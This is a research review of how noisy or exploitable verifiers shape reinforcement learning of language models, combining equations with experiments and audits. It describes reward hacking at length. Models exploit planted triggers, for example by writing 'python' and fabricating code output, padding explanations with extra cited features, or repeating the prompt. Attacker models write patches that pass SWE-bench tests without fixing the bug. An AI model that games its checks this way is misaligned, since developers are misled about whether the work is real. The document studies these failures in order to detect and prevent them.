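*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one question at a time and tracks p, the probability that the model answers it wrongly. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, regardless of anything else about the answer. J is the difference a − b, so a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7.

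The average reward is q = a(1 − p) + bp, which equals a − Jp, and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Subtracting q from each kind of answer's average reward and dividing by σ gives the average advantages:

- correct answers: Jp/σ
- wrong answers: −J(1 − p)/σ

The gap between them is J/σ.

A language model computes its probabilities from scores called logits. If z is the logit for answering wrongly, then p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With step size η, the average update changes z by −ηp(1 − p)J/σ, where the factor p(1 − p) reflects how often the model samples each kind of answer. A small change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Together these give

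dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls. If J is above 0, the share falls towards zero. If J is 0, as it is when the verifier accepts answers at random, the share drifts only by chance. If J is below 0, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, and training drives the model towards always being wrong.

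p changes slowly when the model is almost always wrong or almost always right. With a perfect verifier, p changes about 127 times faster when the model is wrong half the time than when it is wrong 99% of the time. If the model is always wrong, p never changes, because training has no correct answer to reinforce.

Random errors also slow training. Rad and colleagues estimate that it takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5 as when it is 1, although the exact factor also depends on σ. Late in training, the share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, and in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting that share tenfold then takes about 3.2 times as many steps in the first case and ten times as many in the second. In both cases the share approaches zero.

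### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Many training runs add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is usually a weight β times the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Rad and colleagues show that this penalty changes the limit, so that the share of wrong answers settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. That share is below its starting value if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero, and above it if J is negative.

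*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with such a penalty, random errors strictly lower the accuracy at which training settles. After each round of training, the odds of a correct answer equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(J/(βσ)). Random errors always reduce J/σ, which lowers the odds of a correct answer after that round.

Suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time and β is 1, which is a heavy penalty. Training settles at about 68% accuracy with a perfect verifier, and at about 50% with a verifier that has 10% false accepts and 20% false rejects. The model still improves in the second case, but longer training doesn't close the 18-point gap.

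### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems, without a penalty. They treated a test suite's verdicts as correct and flipped some at random. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 steps per run, and measured how often the model solved new problems on its first attempt. Before training, the model scored 12.8%.

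| J | False accepts | False rejects | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim about the final outcome remains untested, because the noisy runs stopped well below the clean one, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell from two passes through the data where those runs would have ended up.

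Of the two runs with a J of 0.3, the one with 70% false rejects scored higher than the one with 70% false accepts. Rad and colleagues link the difference to the late speeds, but those are higher with false accepts, which predicts the opposite. The equation's early speeds fit better. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is 1.56 with false rejects and 0.68 with false accepts. The verifier with false rejects accepts very few answers, so each accepted answer gets a large advantage, and every accepted answer is correct.

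The equation assumes very large groups, but the experiment used groups of eight. At that size, the verifier that wrongly rejects 70% of correct answers rejects all eight answers 73% of the time on such a problem, and the model learns nothing from them. Accounting for this reduces the verifier's speed advantage from a factor of 2.3 to about 1.25.

The equation also implies that the order reverses once the model solves a problem more than half the time, so that at the same J, false rejects alone slow learning more than false accepts alone. This may be why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) found false rejects more damaging when it trained two smaller Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Sampling more answers per question didn't close the gap to training with an exact verifier. This is evidence that more computing power doesn't make up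 for verifier errors, but the experiments didn't directly test what happens after many more training steps.

### Three kinds of answer

The equation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. The following example, built on Rad and colleagues' update rule, drops that assumption. A question has three possible answers: a correct one, a wrong one that the verifier always accepts, and a wrong one that it always rejects. At the start, the model gives the correct answer 20% of the time, the accepted wrong answer 30% of the time, and the rejected wrong answer 50% of the time.

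The verifier accepts every correct answer and 30 of every 80 wrong ones, so J is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If the errors were random, the model would end up always correct.

Call the three shares c, w and r. The verifier accepts a fraction q = c + w of all answers, and both accepted answers get the same advantage, A = √((1 − q)/q). But the model samples the more common answer more often, so its logit gets more of the pushes. On average, the logit of the correct answer rises by ηcA per step and that of the accepted wrong answer by ηwA. The log of the ratio w/c therefore changes at the rate

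ηA(w − c).

Whichever accepted answer starts ahead pulls further ahead. Solving the equations gives the following course, with time in units of 1/η.

| Time | Correct | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.625 |
| 2.6 | 28% | 57% | 15% | 0.20 |
| 9.3 | 20% | 78% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 54 | 5% | 95% | under 0.1% | under 0.001 |
| 270 | 1% | 99% | under 0.01% | under 0.001 |

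Accuracy rises at first, because both accepted answers become more likely as the rejected one becomes less likely. It peaks at 28% and then falls towards zero. The fall is slow because almost every answer in a group by then gets the same reward, which leaves little to learn from. Meanwhile the proxy reward rises steadily from 50% to nearly 100%.

Rad and colleagues remark that their equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment when error rates change during training. This doesn't extend to the present case, where J is positive throughout but the correct share falls from time 2.6 onwards. Recalculating J during training would not reveal the problem until J was close to zero, when most of the answers would already be wrong.

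If the shares start at 30%, 20% and 50% instead, the correct answer is ahead and takes over, even with the same verifier. Rad and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a question with several correct answers, where the most common one at the start crowds out the rest. The illustration applies their formula to accepted answers rather than correct ones.

A small rate of random false rejects removes even this protection. Suppose the verifier rejects the correct answer 10% of the time, so that the three acceptance probabilities are 0.9, 1 and 0. Write pᵢ for the share of each answer and aᵢ for its acceptance probability. Under the same update, the average acceptance rate q changes at the rate

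(η/σ) × the sum of pᵢ²(aᵢ − q)².

This is never negative, and it is zero only when one answer has all the probability. The acceptance rate therefore keeps rising until the model gives a single answer. If all three answers start with some probability, that answer is the accepted wrong one. It can't be the rejected one, whose acceptance rate is zero. To rule out the correct answer, note that the ratio of accepted to rejected wrong answers grows without limit. Once it passes nine to one, the average acceptance rate is above 90%. Since this rate never falls, the model can't end up always answering correctly, which has an acceptance rate of exactly 90%.

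The correct answer may lead for a while. When the starting shares are 30%, 20% and 50%, the correct answer's share rises to about 53% before it starts falling, so a run that stopped early would look like a success.

A real model differs from this in ways that could help or hurt. It uses the same weights for every question, so a trick that is rewarded on one question can spread to others, including questions on which it was rare. The result without false rejects also depends on the update rule. Under a rule that moves each answer's logit by its advantage, regardless of how often the model gives that answer, the two accepted answers would keep their ratio of 20 to 30, and accuracy would settle at 40%. With the 10% false rejects, the model converges to the accepted wrong answer under that rule too.

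Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, found no analysis like Rad and colleagues' for exploitable errors under group-relative updates, and they call this the largest gap in the field. The illustration shows why J alone can't fill it. A theory would also have to include how common each exploit is at the start of training and how often the verifier accepts it compared with correct answers.

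### Correcting the gradient

If the error rates are known, a simple formula removes random errors from the average reward. With false-accept rate f and false-reject rate g, the corrected reward is

(reward − f) / (1 − f − g).

For f = 10% and g = 20%, an accepted answer gets a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. A correct answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

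GRPO cancels this correction. It subtracts the mean reward, which removes the shift, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards instead. They also apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the same error rates apply to every question, the correction to Dr. GRPO just multiplies the reward part of the update by 1/J. This restores the strength of the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but it doesn't change which answers the update favours.

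Estimating the rates requires labelled examples, and a smaller J requires more of them. By El Mansouri and colleagues' bound, estimating J to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 correct and 1,800 wrong examples when J is 0.7, and about 9,700 of each when J is 0.3.

El Mansouri and colleagues' largest gain with a real reward model was on GSM8K, where the correction raised a small Llama model from 52.5% to 59.2%. That reward model rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted only 2% of wrong ones. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. In GRPO runs with two reward models, they also tested the version of the correction that cancels out. By their algebra, this version should train the model exactly as if there were no correction, but it scored 3.7 points lower than uncorrected training with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. The full correction gained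 2.7 and 2.8 points in the same comparison.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. According to Gupta and Joshi, the "backward" correction needs both error rates and becomes noisy as J shrinks, because it divides by J. The "forward" correction needs only the false-reject rate, which can be estimated during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. When false rejects depended on the answer's format, training scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains over a plain rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

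All these corrections assume that the error rates depend only on whether the answer is correct. They fail in the three-answer model, where that assumption is false. The model's overall false-accept rate is 37.5% and its false-reject rate is zero, so the formula gives every accepted answer a reward of 1 and every rejected one −0.6. Wrong answers average 0.375 × 1 − 0.625 × 0.6 = 0, as intended. But the accepted wrong answer still gets 1 every time, the same as the correct answer, so the correction doesn't reduce the reward for the exploit.

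Gupta and Joshi report that, in one study, the forward correction failed when wrong answer keys matched the model's own mistakes, even though it used the true error rates. They found no test of either team's method against a false accept that the learner could exploit.

### How verifier errors limit resampling

A developer can also use a verifier without any training, by sampling answers until the verifier accepts one. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out how accurate this can be. If the model is right with probability s, and the verifier accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, then the accepted answer is correct with probability

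as / (as + b(1 − s)).

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the developer can raise the score required to pass. This lowers both a and b. Accuracy in the limit depends on their ratio, k = a/b, at the strictest settings, and its ceiling is ks/(ks + 1 − s). For a model that is right 20% of the time, the ceiling is 71% if k is 10 and 96% if k is 100. Accuracy can reach 100% only if the verifier's strictest setting still passes some correct answers and no wrong ones.

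Strict settings also require many samples. If the verifier passes 1% of correct answers and 0.1% of wrong ones, the same model needs about 357 attempts on average to get one answer accepted.

The same limit on accuracy applies to best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, best-of-N sampling is never more accurate than rejection sampling with the same average number of samples.

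They also prove that one can't predict the ceiling from results with few samples. Early gains depend on how well the verifier weeds out the answers with the lowest scores, whereas the ceiling depends on the few answers with the highest scores. Whatever accuracy a developer has measured up to some number of samples, some verifiers consistent with those measurements would bring accuracy to 100% with more samples, and others would bring it to zero. In an experiment on GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter verifier and a 32-billion-parameter one gave the same accuracy with few samples but noticeably different accuracy with more.

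One of their results covers reinforcement learning that maximizes acceptance minus a KL penalty with weight β. As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the starting model restricted to the answers that the verifier accepts. The proof doesn't assume that the verifier's errors are random, so it covers the three-answer model, where the limiting policy is correct 40% of the time.

That result describes the best policy under a vanishing penalty, but training may not reach that policy. With no penalty, every policy that gives only accepted answers earns the full proxy reward, and the update rule determines which of them training reaches. In the three-answer model, the softmax update led to the one that is always wrong. If the verifier also rejects 10% of correct answers, even the best policy gets worse as the penalty weakens. Its ratio of accepted wrong answers to correct ones is 1.5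 × e^(0.1/β), which is about four to one at β = 0.1 and grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Before this theory, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already plotted accuracy rising and then falling as optimization continues. It studied learned reward models and used a second reward model to stand in for the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that when answers are either right or wrong, accuracy under best-of-N sampling can fall as N grows only if a higher score sometimes means a lower chance of being correct. For example, suppose one answer in a hundred is wrong but contains a trick that earns the top score. A single sample will contain the trick 1% of the time, but the best of 300 samples will contain it about 95% of the time.

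## Experiments with deliberately planted verifier errors

The three-answer model predicts that an exploitable false accept can take over a training run that random errors would only slow down. Testing this requires knowing the true reward of every answer, so researchers choose a task with an exact verifier, such as arithmetic, and add one error of their choice to a copy of the verifier. The learner trains on the altered copy's verdicts, while the exact verifier scores its answers without influencing training. If the true reward ends up lower than in a run with the exact verifier, the cause is either the planted error or chance variation between runs.

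### Random flips

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and randomly reversed some of the verifier's verdicts. They reversed verdicts by question, so all four of the model's answers to an affected question got the wrong reward. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model scored 5% before training. It peaked at 75.85% with no verdicts reversed and at 72.02% with verdicts reversed on 40% of questions. At 50%, where the rewards carry no information, training collapsed.

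In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran a similar test with Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. Each problem had three unit tests, and a program's reward was the fraction it passed. A flip reversed every test result for all 16 programs the model had written for a problem. The table gives the true score near the end of training, averaged over three to six runs per noise level. The score before training was 0.487.

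| Share of groups flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.806 | 0.355 |

With planted error rates up to 30%, the losses are small but uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8 points.

The model still learns because flipping fewer than half the groups weakens the average training signal without reversing it. Flipping a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens to a fraction p of groups, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, or 40% of it at 30% noise. The experiment also penalized answers without a code block, and the flips did not affect this penalty, so some of the improvement under heavy noise may come from learning the format.

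Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they thought that flipping single answers would hardly add noise. Plesner and colleagues' results suggest that single flips do more harm. With 10% noise, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.883 when flips hit whole groups and at 0.863 when they hit single programs, although only two runs support the second figure. GRPO's group comparison may explain the difference. If all 16 programs in a group are correct, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so every advantage is zero. Flipping one program gives it an advantage of about −3.9, which pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer. When 10% of single programs are flipped, at least one of the 16 is hit more than 80% of the time. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which compares each reward with a learned prediction, so this calculation doesn't apply to their runs. Under GRPO, though, whole-group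 flips are mild noise, and a model that tolerates them may not tolerate other errors at the same rate.

### Models that did not tolerate the noise

In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B learned less than the Qwen models even from exact rewards, and tolerated flipped rewards poorly. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes such differences to how well a model already fits the task. With unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-7B still did reasonably well in mathematics, while Llama-3.1-8B made no meaningful gains. Both models failed on hard logic problems but improved on two kinds of task that suited them, even with random rewards.

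A model's prior knowledge also makes MATH-500 a poor test of noise tolerance. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on it from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. The model may have seen the problems before, because when given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic, where correct rewards helped and random or incorrect ones brought little or no gain. Researchers still disagree about whether memorization is the main cause. Memorization can't fully explain Lv and colleagues' result at 40% noise, because their run with random rewards collapsed on the same benchmark.

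Wrong answer keys are a harsher test than errors drawn at random on each attempt, because a wrong key accepts the same wrong answer every time. Earlier work had found that training on "100% incorrect" answers reduced performance by only about 5%. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026), in an article about a study by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, reports that a significant portion of those answers were correct. When the answers were all wrong, test accuracy fell by over 9%, and current algorithmic improvements didn't prevent the drop.

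### Delay, plateau and collapse on arithmetic

Lv and colleagues also tried a reward that did not depend on the answer. The model received 0.025 for each of 40 phrases, such as "we know that", that appeared in its reasoning. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 70.21% and then fell, because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer. The phrases accompanied good reasoning at first, but the model could also produce them without it.

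Egashira and colleagues studied such errors systematically, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps. At each step, the model answered 64 new questions four times each. The table shows how often each trained model solved new problems on its first attempt. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo solved 16.2%.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
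|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

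The systematic false rejects only delayed learning. The models stopped using the formula marker and then learned almost as well as with the exact verifier. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that rejected every answer in English, which at the start meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. A model can adapt in this way only if some correct answer can pass. If a verifier rejects every answer to a certain type of question, the model learns nothing from those questions.

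By about step 50, the verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer. The answers in a group then nearly always got the same reward, so training stalled. Another verifier accepted only half of that range, either the values above the true answer or the values below it. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the true reward ended up lower, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range probably teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

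The "Certainly" model mostly wrote ordinary worked solutions with the word at the front, while the "python" model wrote code that nothing executed, then made up the output. The plateau made the "Certainly" version of Qwen less reliable, but with 16 attempts at each problem it still solved 90.0% of them at least once, close to the 91.0% for exact training. The "python" version solved 4.0%, so the collapse removed nearly all its ability to do the task.

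The pattern held over three runs per setting and in a shorter test with OLMo3-32B. It is less certain which errors only delay learning and which make it plateau. When the verifier rejected half of correct answers at random, OLMo finished 13.5 points below the run with an exact verifier, and the 500-step test was too short to show whether it would have caught up.

### Conditional advantage

Both keywords earned the same reward, so the difference must come from the behaviour that accompanies them. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger. Suppose one of four answers is correct, with a true advantage of 1.73, and the other three have −0.58 each. A trigger that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of about 0.58, while a trigger that appears only in wrong answers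 has −0.58.

They then chose 51 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of answers at the start of training. They trained OLMo3-7B once for each phrase, using a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing that phrase.

| Phrase | Frequency at start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | Uses the phrase in correct solutions |
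| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeats the prompt instead of answering |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | Uses the phrase in correct solutions |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Drops the phrase and solves the problem |

Phrases that appeared with correct answers usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because training on correct answers also made them more common. Phrases that appeared with wrong answers led to collapse if they were common and tended to disappear if they were rare. This fits the three-answer model, in which the initial shares determine whether the correct answer or the exploit takes over. The same error can therefore be harmless for another model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it.

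A developer can estimate conditional advantage before training, but only by checking a sample of answers exactly. The developer also has to know what triggers the error, which is hard unless the error was planted.

### When the error fires only sometimes

The "python" error did much less harm when the verifier made it only some of the time. When the verifier accepted 80% of wrong answers containing the word, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's true reward fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the error, and training was only slightly slower than with the exact verifier.

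A likely reason is that correct answers always pass. If wrong "python" answers pass half the time, they receive less reward than average once the model is right more than half the time, so training makes them less common. If they always pass, they receive as much reward as correct answers, however good the model becomes.

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional use of the exact verifier could keep a run from failing. When they used it once every ten steps, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. For the "python" error, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact verifier on every second step. The models usually kept the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The damaged verifier then accepted everything and had no further influence, so the models learned only from the steps with the exact verifier.

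### Errors in judging reasons

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to explanations. In the task, an access policy allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and whether the request contains personal data. The learner, Qwen3-4B, receives the request, the policy and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision.

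There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all and find every minimal sufficient reason. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that no longer does so if any feature is removed. The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, with recall, the share of one such reason that the explanation covers. An explanation that cites eight features, including the only three that matter, has a precision of 0.375, a recall of 1 and a true reward of about 0.55.

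The researchers built seven kinds of damaged verifier and trained against each for 150 steps. The true reward was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Fault | Selection error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features guarantee the decision, and ignores extra ones | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
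| Recall-only | Checks how much of a minimal reason the explanation covers, and ignores extra features | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Extraction noise | Misreads whether the text cites each feature, 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Stale policy | Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse taxonomy | Can't tell related features apart | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a model instead of a program to find the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

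The sufficiency verifier rewarded padding. In the first run, it gave the final explanations an average score of 0.940, although the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations didn't get longer, so a developer who monitored only their length would have missed the problem.

The outcome-only verifier failed in a different way. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually got full marks. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal, and the true reward stayed close to its starting value.

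Extraction noise did more damage than the random flips in the other experiments. With ten features, misreading each one 15% of the time affects about 80% of explanations. Under an earlier training recipe that did not limit gradient size, a run with this noise fell to 0.083, but one run with the exact verifier also fell to 0.401, so some collapses come from unstable training and not from the verifier alone.

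### Predicting the outcome from an audit

The selection error in the table comes from an audit that can be done without a training run. The researchers wrote test explanations with known faults and compared them in pairs. Selection error is how often the damaged verifier scores the worse explanation higher, with ties counting as half. The audit also records whether the verifier's scores are too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

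The audit separates the outcomes well when combined with a short pilot run that measures how often all the rewards in a group are equal. Optimistic verifiers with a high selection error led to padding or, when their rewards were nearly always equal, to stalled training. Pessimistic verifiers with a high selection error diluted the learning signal. Verifiers that ranked explanations almost correctly did little harm, even when their scores were wrong. For example, the stale-policy verifier scored the final explanations more than 0.3 too low, but the model trained as well as it did with exact rewards.

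Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula for the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with exact training:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal.

The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.207, close to the actual 0.204. But the researchers ran the audit used in the formula after those training runs, so the formula did not predict the result in advance.

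A second implementation tested whether the results held with different software and hardware and, in some runs, a different model, Phi-3.5-mini. The same types of outcome recurred, and the sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten runs, clearly more than chance in seven. The size of the damage did not replicate, averaging 0.218 in the first set of runs but ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 in the second. In the first replication, the formula predicted damage of 0.389 for the outcome-only verifier, but the actual damage was 0.033. The researchers tested whether the number of trainable weights, numerical precision or longer training explained the smaller damage, and none did.

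The experiments also used adapted versions of 14 real access policies, nine for training and five for testing. The audit gave similar results there, but the task was so easy that even exact training had no signal in 85 of 150 steps, and no verifier did measurable damage. The audit is therefore useful for spotting a dangerous verifier, but it can't predict how much harm that verifier will do.

### False accepts against false rejects

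In all of these experiments, the verifier's overall error rate predicts the outcome poorly. Results differ on which kind of error is worse, largely because the experiments used different kinds of planted error.

Whether random false rejects or random false accepts do more harm varies, even within one study. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, rejecting half of correct answers hurt OLMo more than accepting half of wrong ones, but hurt Qwen slightly less. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found false rejects worse on school mathematics. The earlier equation for random errors allows such differences, because which error does more harm depends on how often the model is already right.

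Plesner and colleagues set the false-accept and false-reject rates separately in 25 runs, but their design can't show which error does more harm. Each error applied to a whole group of programs at once. A false accept turned every test result into a pass, and a false reject turned every result into a failure. Either error alone gave all the programs in the group the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them except through the format penalty. The verdicts reversed only when both errors occurred together. Swapping the two rates therefore makes practically no difference to what the model learns about correctness.

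The evidence that false accepts do more harm than false rejects is clearer for systematic errors, since a model that avoids a false reject still has to give correct answers. Arunkumar and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their first set of runs, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking. The ratio in the second set was 3.2, but its 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

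### Small models and simple errors

Most of these models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, and small models may make exploitable errors look safer than they are. Gupta and Joshi point out that a model too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit it. Arunkumar and colleagues saw something similar with Phi-3.5-mini, which the sufficiency verifier barely damaged at first (0.017) but damaged more (0.087) after extra fine-tuning had made the model better at the task.

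The planted errors may also exaggerate the danger because the keywords were easy to produce and worked every time. When Egashira and colleagues instead made the verifier accept any answer within a certain length range, the models had trouble hitting the range, and most runs were only delayed. Real verifiers can also have several faults that interact. When the researchers combined the "Certainly" error with the rejection of English answers, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed. OLMo had only plateaued with the "Certainly" error alone and had learned to get around the language rule, but it collapsed completely under the combination.

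## Audits and training runs with the verifiers people use

Unlike researchers who plant an error in the verifier, developers who train against an ordinary test suite or judge model usually don't know which wrong answers it accepts. They can find out with an audit, which compares the verifier's verdicts with a more reliable standard. An audit measures how often the verifier errs on a given set of answers, but only a training run can show whether a learner will exploit those errors.

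### Answer matchers

An answer matcher compares a model's final answer with an answer key. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular matchers on mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on a harder problem set, because fixed rules miss equivalences such as 90° and 0.5π. They also rejected a larger share of the correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

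Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested matchers without a grader by rewriting reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, so every rejection must be an error. Four widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same inputs. Xin also found that one matcher wrongly accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Its tolerance is a fixed fraction of the correct value, and an error of one is 0.01% of 10,000.

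False rejects measurably hurt training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and training with these errors fixed raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

### Test suites

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of bug reports from open-source software projects, each with the project's own fix and a set of tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model try to write patches for 49 of these tasks that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. The first version of the audit reported success on 14 tasks (28.6%), and Gupta and Joshi's survey gives almost the same figure, 28.5%. Rajan then ran the patches and the real fixes to compare them. On three of the 14 tasks, the model had passed only by submitting the real fix, so the corrected figure is 22.4%.

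The result depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as a wrong patch. A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix may be a valid alternative, so the last column includes only differences on a case the bug report describes.

| Attacker | Sees part of the real fix? | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference is on a reported case |
|---|---|---|---|
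| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Models that are trying to solve the task produce far fewer wrong patches. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests, taken from a set used to train an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% differed from the real fix on a reported case, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong, compared with 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third. Earlier work found somewhat higher rates. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), one study of three systems found that 7.8% of patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were wrong.

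On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan found that a single attempt at an attack succeeded on 8.0% of tasks, but only 0.9% of the leading models' passing patches could be confirmed wrong. Both figures are lower bounds. They suggest that the tests would accept more wrong patches than these models currently produce, and a learner under enough pressure to pass the tests could start producing them.

Adding tests to block bad patches can also block correct ones. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the known bad patches, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result rejected the real fix. A judge model rated seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Human-written tests also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of the tasks did so.

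Model-written checkers can work well when the property to check has a precise definition. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model wrote a separate checker for each theorem in a collection from group and ring theory. A human expert reviewed 177 verdicts on a trained model's answers and found that two of the 101 accepted answers were wrong and two of the 76 rejected answers were right. The researchers found no sign that the learner had exploited the checkers.

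### Judge models

Judge models can recognize equivalent answers that fixed rules miss, but they accept wrong answers more often. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison on MATH-500 in which a judge model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based matcher accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

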